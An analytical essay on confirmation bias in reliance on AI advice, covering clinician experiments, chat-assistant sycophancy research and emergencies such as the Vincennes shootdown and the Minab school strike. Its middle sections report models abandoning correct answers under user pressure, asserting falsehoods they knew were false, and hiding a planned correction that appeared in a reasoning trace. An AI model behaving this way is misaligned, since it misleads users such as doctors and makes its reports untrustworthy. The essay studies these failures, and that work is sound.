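In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues used the same data to test for confirmation bias. They selected 216 cases in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than 5 points. The further the AI's estimate was from the first estimate, the further the final estimate was from the AI's, with a slope of 0.61. They concluded that people follow wrong advice more closely when it resembles their own mistake.

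A slope of 0.61 means that, on average, 61% of the original gap remained. Someone who always moves 39% of the way to the AI's estimate would produce this result. They would finish 6.1 points from an estimate that started 10 points away, and 24.4 points from one that started 40 points away. They end up closer to the nearer estimate even though they gave both the same weight. A similar slope (0.52) appeared among final estimates that were right, so the pattern is not specific to shared error.

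The same reasoning explains the surprising result for time pressure. The slope fell from 0.65 without the limit to 0.56 with it, which means that people closed 44% of the gap with the AI, up from 35%. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, but a general move towards the AI is enough to explain the lower slope. The anchoring analysis found such a move, of about the same size across all the estimates. The change in slope is also only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be chance.

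Rosbach and colleagues recognised that their first result could arise even if people gave all advice the same weight, so they ran a second analysis to rule this out. They took the cases where the person's first estimate was wrong and compared those where the AI's advice was within 15 points of that estimate with those where it was further away. People gave the advice a weight of 0.60 when it was near and 0.43 when it was further away. With a fixed weight, the two figures should have been about equal.

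This difference of 0.17 is no larger than its standard error of about 0.18. The estimate for near advice is especially uncertain because it comes from only 78 cases, and the participant's number and the AI's were so close in those cases that their effects are hard to separate.

The choice of cases could also have created the difference, because the analysis kept only final estimates that were wrong by more than 5 points. Suppose the true figure is 50%, a pathologist first says 80% and the AI says 52%. The analysis excludes her if she accepts the advice and answers 53%, but includes her if she moves only to 75%. The distant group therefore loses people who followed good advice.

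In the near group, the selection has the opposite effect. Suppose the truth is again 50%, the pathologist first estimates 60% and the AI estimates 65%. The analysis includes her if she moves towards the AI and answers 62%, but not if she moves away from it and answers 54%. Both effects make people look more willing to follow advice that is close to their own view.

Participants in the pathology experiment gave their two estimates two weeks apart, and few people would give exactly the same number twice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so we can't tell how much the estimates would have changed anyway. The task is hard enough that in *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two experienced pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour in 136 slides differed by more than 20 points on 37% of them. One person's two estimates might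 differ less.

Such noise badly distorts the normalised weight of advice, a score from 0 to 1 that ignores the direction of a change. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, ignores the AI, and is equally likely to say 35% or 45% on the second look.

| AI's estimate | Score if she says 45% | Score if she says 35% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
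| 70% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

A person who ignores the AI can still seem to rely heavily on advice near her first estimate and hardly at all on distant advice, because her second estimate varies by chance. Rosbach and colleagues found average reliance scores of 0.55 for near advice and 0.49 for distant advice, and random variation alone could produce a difference in that direction. It could also explain part of the rise in reliance under time pressure. If hurrying makes her second estimate vary by 10 points instead of 5, her average score for advice of 70% rises from 0.15 to 0.27, although she is still ignoring the advice.

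The regressions are more robust, but they can still be biased. A noisy first estimate is a poor record of what the pathologist thought of the image, so the regression gives it too little weight. It can then attribute some of the effect of the pathologist's own opinion to the AI, because both judged the same cells. This bias may well have been worse under the time limit, when participants' first estimates were less accurate.

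Even if pathologists do prefer advice close to their own estimates, that preference is not necessarily a bias. This AI was accurate on some images and far off on others, so an estimate close to the pathologist's own is some evidence that the AI has read that image well, and it deserves more weight. The preference becomes a bias when she gives such an estimate too much weight given how often she and the AI make the same errors.

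Participants were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their first estimate (3.9 on a five-point scale) than when it was far from it (3.2). The AI's agreement could have falsely reassured them, but differences in image clarity could also explain this, since a clear image makes people confident and may also bring their estimates closer to the AI's.

### A test without the two-week gap

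Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) avoided most of the noise by asking for each doctor's first and final estimates in one sitting. In their study, *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, 157 British family doctors read descriptions of 20 patients and estimated each one's risk of bowel cancer. They then saw their estimate alongside that of an established risk calculator and entered a final figure. To keep their first answer, they had to retype it, so that nobody would keep it just to save effort.

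The doctors discounted distant advice only a little. On average they started 16.5 points from the calculator's estimate and moved 10.2 points towards it. Each extra point of disagreement moved them by about 0.8 points when the calculator was close and about 0.6 points when it was 50 points away. The most distant advice moved them at least as far as moderately distant advice, which we would not expect if people rejected advice because it strongly contradicted them.

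Participants finished near the midpoint between their first estimate and the calculator's figure in only 12% of cases, even though their average weight of advice was 0.54. They ignored the calculator in 29% of cases and adopted its figure exactly in 27%. They moved less from their first estimate when they had been more certain of it.

Agreement still made the doctors more confident. Pálfi and colleagues asked them for the narrowest range they were almost certain contained their estimate. This range shrank after they saw the calculator's figure, most of all when that figure was close to their own. Doctors can therefore be quite open to contradiction and still become too confident when the calculator agrees with them.

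In 215 cases the doctor and the calculator gave exactly the same figure. The weight of advice is undefined for these cases, so researchers who rely on it will miss any false confirmation in them. The experiment also had no deadline. Cancer risk is unfamiliar to estimate, so the doctors may not have been very attached to their first figures.

### Selective use of advice

Other studies suggest that people accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. Rosbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations on patients more when these matched their own judgement. Psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match. Some of that scepticism can be rational, just as it can be rational to doubt an informant who contradicts a well-founded forecast.

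People can use an AI's explanations selectively, as evidence for a view they already hold. In a study by Wysocki and colleagues, clinicians decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients who had COVID-19. They used the AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, but did not change their minds when the explanations contradicted them. So an explanation that lists low oxygen as a reason for admission may make a doctor who already favours admission more certain, without swaying a colleague who favours discharge.

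The prior belief can also be a stereotype. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype about a group. They found this pattern in one experiment in the Netherlands, where it was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert. It did not appear when they repeated the test with civil servants, but that test came soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made officials more careful.

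### When people stick and when they switch

People's initial confidence seems to partly determine whether they are more likely to keep a wrong view or accept wrong advice. The pathologists who had more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their first estimate. Certainty had a similar effect among the family doctors, as did confidence among people who compared faces in the experiment by Hua and colleagues. When an AI contradicts them, confident experts are therefore more likely to hold on to a wrong view, while hesitant people are more likely to accept wrong advice.

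Experts may be less protected against wrong AI advice than their confidence suggests. In the skin-lesion study, the 15 clinicians with the best first-round results switched from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in 12 of 26 cases, while the 20 with the worst results did so in 6 of 24. With the AI, the best clinicians' accuracy fell from 87% to 81%, and the worst clinicians' rose from 47% to 64%. Rosenbacke concludes that the best should avoid relying on the AI and the worst should rely on it more.

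Wies and colleagues grouped clinicians by their accuracy in the first round, when each had diagnosed only about 14 lesions. Luck put some clinicians in the best group and others in the worst, so the two groups would probably have moved closer together in a second round even without AI. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the change came from the advice.

Trust seems to affect how often people follow the AI more than how well they judge when to follow it. Rosenbacke compared cases in the same study where clinicians reported very high trust in the AI's answer with those where they reported very low trust.

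| Clinician's first diagnosis | AI | Changed diagnosis, high trust | Changed diagnosis, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 86% | 16% |
| Right | Wrong | 91% | 6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 50% |
| Right | Right | 1% | 41% |

When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians who trusted it accepted its answer as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When the AI shared their error, they almost never corrected it. Clinicians who distrusted the AI corrected half of these shared errors, but also abandoned 41% of the diagnoses that they and the AI both had right. Trust may not have caused all of these differences, since a clinician who has decided against the AI's answer is likely to report low trust in it.

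Forming a view before seeing the advice does not always help people resist it. In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI output in 36% of cases when they saw it before making their own assessment and 34% when they saw it after. Swaroop and colleagues had earlier found a clearer benefit from answering first, especially under time pressure.

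When an AI contradicts a person's first view, underreliance can do more harm than overreliance because a good AI is usually right. In the skin-lesion study, clinicians made 160 errors by rejecting right advice and 64 by accepting wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment with radiologists and novices. The balance between these errors would change with a less accurate AI.

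## Do AI chat assistants bring up contrary evidence?

A risk calculator gives the same figure whether or not the doctor suspects a clot, but a chat assistant's answer depends partly on how the doctor asks. If the doctor asks "What points to a clot in this patient?" instead of "Why has this patient collapsed?", even a good answer may leave out a normal ultrasound in the chart.

The assistant also writes just as smoothly when it has little evidence, so its prose doesn't show the doctor which claims are well supported. Unlike an alarm, a chat assistant may change its answer when the doctor objects. A doctor who objects until the assistant agrees, and then treats its agreement as support, is counting their own opinion twice. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the cost of accuracy "sycophancy".

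### How people put their questions

People seem to ask more one-sided questions of a chat assistant than of a search engine. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (*Generative Echo Chamber?*, 2024) had 115 American adults research a political question, such as whether to cancel student debt. Some used web search and others a chat assistant built on GPT-4, but every system drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. For each person, the researchers took the percentage of queries that fitted the person's existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with web search and 15.0 with the chat assistant. Adding references to the assistant's answers made no difference.

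People typed only three or four queries each, so the gap is about half a query per person. It had no detectable effect on their stated attitudes or on the essays they wrote afterwards. However, chat users more strongly favoured an article that shared their view over one that opposed it.

A second study, with 223 people, added assistants biased towards or against the user's view. The agreeing assistant raised the one-sidedness of people's queries from 15.6 points with the neutral assistant to 42.9. The opposing assistant lowered it only to 12.3, a difference that could be due to chance. People noticed when the assistant opposed them, but they did not rate the agreeing one as significantly more biased in their favour than the neutral one. A doctor may therefore not notice when an assistant is biased towards her view.

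### How training can produce sycophancy

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it on example questions and answers. Most models then go through preference training. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

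This process can magnify a slight preference for agreement. Suppose that, before preference training, a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time and corrects it half the time, and that people choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. A standard reward model would score agreement higher by the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.2. Developers usually also penalise the chat model for straying from its earlier behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, the highest-scoring behaviour is:

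odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before × e^(0.2/β)

With β set at 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the model would agree with the mistake 88% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this ideal, but it still shifts the odds in the same direction.

Users seem to prefer sycophantic assistants. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted a sycophantic assistant more, rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again.

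Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models. Their three tests covered giving up right answers, echoing users' opinions and giving excessive support in personal advice. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The question-and-answer stage also used 7 to 43 times as many training examples as preference training.

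On the test of giving up right answers, where higher scores are worse, models that had only learned to predict text scored between 59% and 78%, and the finished models between 43% and 68%. The text-prediction models had not been trained on human approval, so such training can hardly have caused this part of the problem.

Preference training could have contributed indirectly to the rest of the sycophancy, because larger models that had gone through it wrote a sizeable share of the example answers. The preferred answers in the preference data also showed more of the internal pattern that Yang and colleagues associate with sycophancy than the rejected answers did. The three models are also far smaller than the leading commercial systems, whose training data is secret. For now, the evidence suggests that a developer who works only on the preference stage will leave much of the sycophancy in place.

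### Evidence that always fits

An assistant can mislead without saying anything false. The emergency doctor, 80% sure of a clot, asks the assistant for signs that fit one, and it finds three in the chart. If she treats each sign as independent and twice as likely with a clot as without, her odds rise from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1, or 97%. But an assistant asked for such signs could find three in almost any breathless patient. Finding them is about as likely without a clot as with one, a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the doctor should still be about 80% sure.

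Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general version of this point. Their hypothetical user follows Bayes' rule perfectly but wrongly assumes that the assistant's examples are a fair sample of the world. When the assistant picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, each such user grows surer of their initial hypothesis, but on average they get no closer to the truth, even if they have no confirmation bias.

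Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of the 2-4-6 task, in which the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the first round, GPT-5.1 supplied the sets, and the researchers varied how it chose them.

| How the assistant chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
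|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that obeyed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the person's stated rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's stated rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm whatever the person thought. Its users became more confident, although only about one in seventeen found the rule. In the random group, 16% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group whose sets fitted their rule. These missing ratings can't explain the difference in confidence between the two groups, because the random group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points if all the missing people had kept their first rating.

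Random examples helped more than examples chosen to contradict the person. A likely reason is that a contradicting example can rule out one guess but not similar ones. Someone who thinks the rule is "numbers rise by two" and then sees 2, 8, 14 can switch to "evenly spaced", which is also wrong. Random examples rule out many wrong guesses at once. Likewise, a doctor who suspects a clot may learn more from a fair summary of the patient's chart than from an assistant that only argues against that diagnosis.

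Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible reasons for the ordinary chatbot's behaviour. One is training on approval. Another is that the model may interpret a request for help with a hypothesis as a request to verify it, in which case a doctor could get a more balanced answer by asking a different question.

### Advice on quarrels and diagnoses

Cheng and colleagues studied a setting in which people care about the answer. They first compared 11 models with human advisers, and the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the advisers did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Many of these models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

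In one of Cheng and colleagues' three experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic assistant were afterwards more convinced that they had been right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, by about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends, by about 0.5 points. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people read a reply about an imaginary quarrel. The effects were larger, and making the reply less warm or attributing it to a human did not significantly change them.

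Part of the cause may be what the replies leave out. In an exploratory analysis in a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Users who received those replies may therefore not have had to answer the strongest evidence against their own account.

A trial with physicians comes closer to the emergency doctor's situation. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors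 into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the adjusted loss in them was about 28 points.

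The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice, which physicians working alone would also have lacked. The trial does show that optional use and 20 hours of training were not enough to protect physicians from the errors.

### Do current models challenge a false premise?

A doctor may ask a question that rests on a mistake, such as how to treat a clot that the patient does not have. Models have become better at objecting to such questions. Arena describes BullshitBench, a test of 100 nonsense questions in five fields, including medicine. Before late 2025, models from every vendor accepted such questions at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Anthropic's Claude models then began to push back more than 70% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on a 2026 Anthropic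 model, reports that on a separate test of false premises, Claude Mythos Preview answered honestly 80% of the time and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so 76% of the time.

Some small models perform much worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions containing false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. It made up an answer to 69% of them, while comparable small models did so for roughly 7% to 26%. A hospital that needs an aid to work without a network connection could easily end up using a model of this size.

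Telling a model to look for false assumptions does not necessarily help. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a small Llama model with that instruction challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound questions. A challenge was only 1.3 times as likely when the premise was false, so it should barely have changed the user's mind. A small Qwen model challenged sound questions slightly more often than those with false premises. The Llama model did better when it was asked for a challenge only if a probe predicted, from the model's internal activity, that the premise was false. It then challenged only 14% of sound questions, though also fewer false premises (42%), which made a challenge three times as likely when the premise was false.

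### Do they keep a correct answer under pressure?

Models can change a right answer even when the user offers no argument. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when given a false counter-claim. Across the five models in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), appeals to authority produced sycophantic answers 45% of the time and social pressure 40%.

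Longer arguments lead models to assert falsehoods much more often. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, used one AI model to play a user who never gives up a false belief and finds a new argument for it at every turn. They tested four commercial models against this simulated user on 100 questions with false premises. The table shows how often the models ended up asserting the falsehood, including the few cases where they had missed it from the start.

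| Model | Missed the error in the first reply | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

The models usually had the right information when they gave in. Some models write a reasoning trace before replying. Tang and colleagues analysed these traces in cases where the model gave in, and found that 50% to 89% still contained the correct position. In one example, DeepSeek's trace described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

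Few doctors would argue for 25 turns, and a simulated user who can never concede is an extreme test. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used gentler conversations, with five user messages each, and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On average, the eight models dropped a well-supported position without good reason in 33% of the 390 conversations designed to test sycophancy. The models' failure rates for all kinds of sycophancy, including undeserved praise, ranged from 26% to 64% of conversations. Where possible, Pulipaka and colleagues selected scenarios that another version of DeepSeek had failed, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

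Instructions can greatly reduce the problem. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. The replies also became colder and more often ignored what users had shared about their feelings. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided most of these side effects on the four models they tried, and GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate was 8.2%. For a doctor with two minutes to decide, the gain in accuracy would justify a curt reply.

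Newer models are not always better in this respect. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more often discouraging or moralising. But Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

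### Confidence and late evidence

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* was very poorly calibrated on factual questions. Its confidence was near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy, so a doctor could learn nothing useful from that figure.

Declining to answer is another way for a model to express doubt. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score, which takes both into account, was about the same. The change could still be for the worse in an emergency, where acting on a wrong answer may do far more harm than getting no answer.

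Models should also change their answer when good evidence arrives late. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with about 54 scenarios in which the user supplied new facts that justified a revision, such as a colleague's verified admission of guilt. All eight models revised their answers, with or without the accuracy instruction. This is the most encouraging result in the 2026 tests, although the conversations were short and the user stated the new fact directly. In an emergency, the clean ultrasound might appear as one line in a long chart, and the assistant would have to notice, without being asked, that the result contradicts a diagnosis it endorsed an hour earlier.

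Models also have trouble looking for evidence against their own hypotheses. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) gives them the 2-4-6 task and counts how often they test numbers that would contradict their current guess. It cites an earlier version of the task in which no model solved more than 26% of the problems.

### What hurry might change

Only one of these experiments with people, the trial by Qazi and colleagues, reports a time limit, and none reports adding a stressor. The limit allowed more than 12 minutes per case and was the same for everyone, so the trial can't show the effect of time pressure. Any conclusion about emergencies is therefore indirect.

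Time pressure would probably make the omission of contrary evidence worse. A doctor in a rush is likely to type a short question that names the suspected diagnosis, read the first lines of the answer and act. She has less time to ask for evidence against a clot, or to compare a fluent answer with the chart. This is consistent with the earlier experiments on deadlines, in which people tended to stay with the first answer they had.

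On the other hand, a model has fewer chances to give in during a short exchange. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, and the commercial models in *SPINE* caught at least 92% of false premises in their first replies. The risk would be greater in a crisis that lasts for hours, with the same conversation open throughout.

A stressed doctor's messages might also affect how the assistant responds. Tang and colleagues had a simulated user try different tactics on models, and emotional appeals had the strongest association with a model weakening its position. Models did so in 44% of the turns that used such appeals. A frightened doctor who types that the patient is dying and needs the drug now would be making an emotional appeal without meaning to.

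## How was contrary evidence lost in real emergencies?

An organisation can lose contrary evidence at four points in a decision. Nobody may collect it, as when no one performs an ultrasound on the collapsed patient. It may be stored where the doctor will not see it, such as in another hospital's records. The doctor may have it on screen but misread it. Or the doctor may read it correctly and give the clot-dissolving drug anyway.

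Experiments on confirmation bias mostly concern how people misread or overrule evidence, because the experimenter usually gives it to them. In a real emergency, the evidence may never reach the person who decides, in which case being open-minded doesn't help. The table sorts six incidents by how contrary evidence was lost.

| Incident | Contrary evidence | What happened to it | Time to use it | What the machine did |
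|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | The "attack" had only five missiles | An officer used it | Minutes | Gave a false warning |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The aircraft was climbing | Displayed but misread | Under 4 minutes | Tracked the climb correctly |
| Überlingen collision, 2002 | A cockpit instruction to climb | Seen but overruled | 36 seconds | Gave the right instruction |
| Barisha raid, Syria, 2019 | Who was in a vehicle | Apparently not collected | Not known | Detected the vehicle |
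| Minab school, 2026 | A note that the site had changed, and warnings of old data | Stored but not connected, and reportedly overruled | About seven years | Disputed |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | The intelligence behind a report | Left unexamined until late | Not known | Misidentified the cargo |

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

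The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Crew members had told the captain that the airliner was descending, but in the recordings it climbed throughout and was at about 12,000 feet when the ship fired. A crew member had also reported a military identification code associated with F-14s, but the recordings contained only a civilian code from the airliner. He had probably left his equipment set to the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

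Misreading such evidence distorts judgement more than missing it does. Suppose the captain thought an attack and an airliner equally likely, that an airliner was five times as likely as an attacker to be climbing, and that an attacker was five times as likely as an airliner to be descending. Missing the evidence would have left his estimate of an attack at 50%, while correctly reading the aircraft as climbing would have lowered it to 17% and misreading it as descending would have raised it to 83%.

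Fogarty's team concluded that crew members who already believed the aircraft was an F-14 had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, which the team called "scenario fulfillment", and that stress probably contributed. The army analysts in Tolcott's experiments did something similar without being under fire. But Fogarty's team inferred the distortion partly from what people remembered afterwards, and the ship's displays could explain some of it more simply. The large screens did not show altitude, so to find out whether an aircraft was climbing, a crew member had to read its altitude on a small display and compare successive readings.

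Later analysts have also pointed out that the airliner's track number changed during the encounter, and that its old number was reassigned to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen the US aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. On this account, even an unbiased person could have made the mistake.

The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first treated the aircraft as a possible threat. In that time, one officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark but overruled it. A false report had already replaced another piece of contrary evidence. The Navy's later work on displays for such decisions grew out of this incident.

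### Überlingen

In the Überlingen collision, a crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the correct one from their collision-avoidance system. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the jet's collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb. The cargo plane's system instructed its crew to descend, and they did. The Russian crew also kept descending, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

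According to the German accident investigators, the Russian crew had 36 seconds between the system's instruction to climb and the collision. The co-pilot pointed out this instruction, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend, which must have sounded like confirmation, but he did not know what instructions the system had given either crew.

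The captain's choice was more defensible than it looks now. A controller normally has a wider view of the traffic than a pilot, and the rules and manuals then available to the Russian crew did not clearly state which instruction took priority. But the captain lacked a sense of how the two sources of advice fitted together. The two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Each crew could safely follow its system only if the other crew did not do the opposite of what its own system advised.

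The usual advice to be sceptical of automation would have made this accident more likely. The equipment that might have warned the controller earlier was also partly out of service for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the danger and tried to warn him by phone, but could not get through.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media have given higher totals. The US had struck the area, and its early assessments suggested it was responsible, but it has not formally accepted blame or published its investigation. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials.

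The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iran fenced it off and converted it into a school more than ten years ago, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes satellite images, taken years before the attack, that show dividing walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings.

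A US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, according to a Bloomberg report from June described in Zerkalo.az's *Bloomberg* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, says the note went no further because the analyst had used a digital tool with no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

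The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

The evidence described so far was stored but never connected. In July, CNN reported that commanders had also overruled evidence they saw. Its sources said that alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged intelligence on possible targets as years out of date and in need of rechecking. Senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), and the sources thought this had contributed directly to the strike.

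The two accounts are compatible, because the note and the alerts contained different information. The note was about this building, while an alert meant only that a record was old, and most old records of military bases are probably still correct. Suppose 400 targets have such an alert and 0.5% of them have become civilian buildings. A commander who considers each alert separately will find that the target is 99.5% likely to be military. But the full list includes two civilian buildings on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. The alerts are therefore a strong reason to recheck the list, even though each is weak evidence about its own target.

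### Tempo and staffing

Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the opening attack, an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target for half an hour that day would have taken 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working around the clock, which a large military could provide.

The target could also have been checked before that day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports from interviews with former military leaders that the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance. The military had about seven years to act on the analyst's note. Human reviewers would normally also have looked at each target again in the last day or two before the strike. Time pressure could explain why nobody caught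 the error in that final check, but not why it had gone uncorrected until then.

An optional procedure called target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone did it at Minab.

Staff cuts may have removed another safeguard. The Pentagon keeps lists of hospitals, schools and other protected sites that its forces must not attack. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that updates to the lists stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. A ProPublica report reposted as Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, cut a team for preventing civilian harm from ten people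 to one and restored only a handful of positions during the war. A CENTCOM spokesman denied that only one person had the job, according to TribLive, but gave no other figure.

Bryant also said the protected-site lists were known to be out of date while he was there, and the analyst's note was lost years before the cuts. A larger staff might have found the school in time, but earlier, better-staffed teams had missed the failure.

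### How much of the Minab strike was due to AI?

Much of the dispute concerns the Maven Smart System, military software built by the American company Palantir. Defense One (2026) describes its three main functions as generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage afterwards. It finds possible targets by cross-referencing public and secret sources, including the military databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

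On one reading, AI had little to do with the strike. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the cause was probably a common kind of human error, not new technology. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that this compound was probably on a list people had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

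On the other reading, AI played a larger part in the failure. According to Chennamkulath's summary of a Bloomberg report, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation said the chain of failures included compressed timelines, heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, outdated intelligence and a wrong classification. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* refers to the school's inclusion on an AI-generated target list but calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

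Accounts also differ on what the AI did that day. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was embedded in Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven. Pentagon officials insist that people decide whether to strike.

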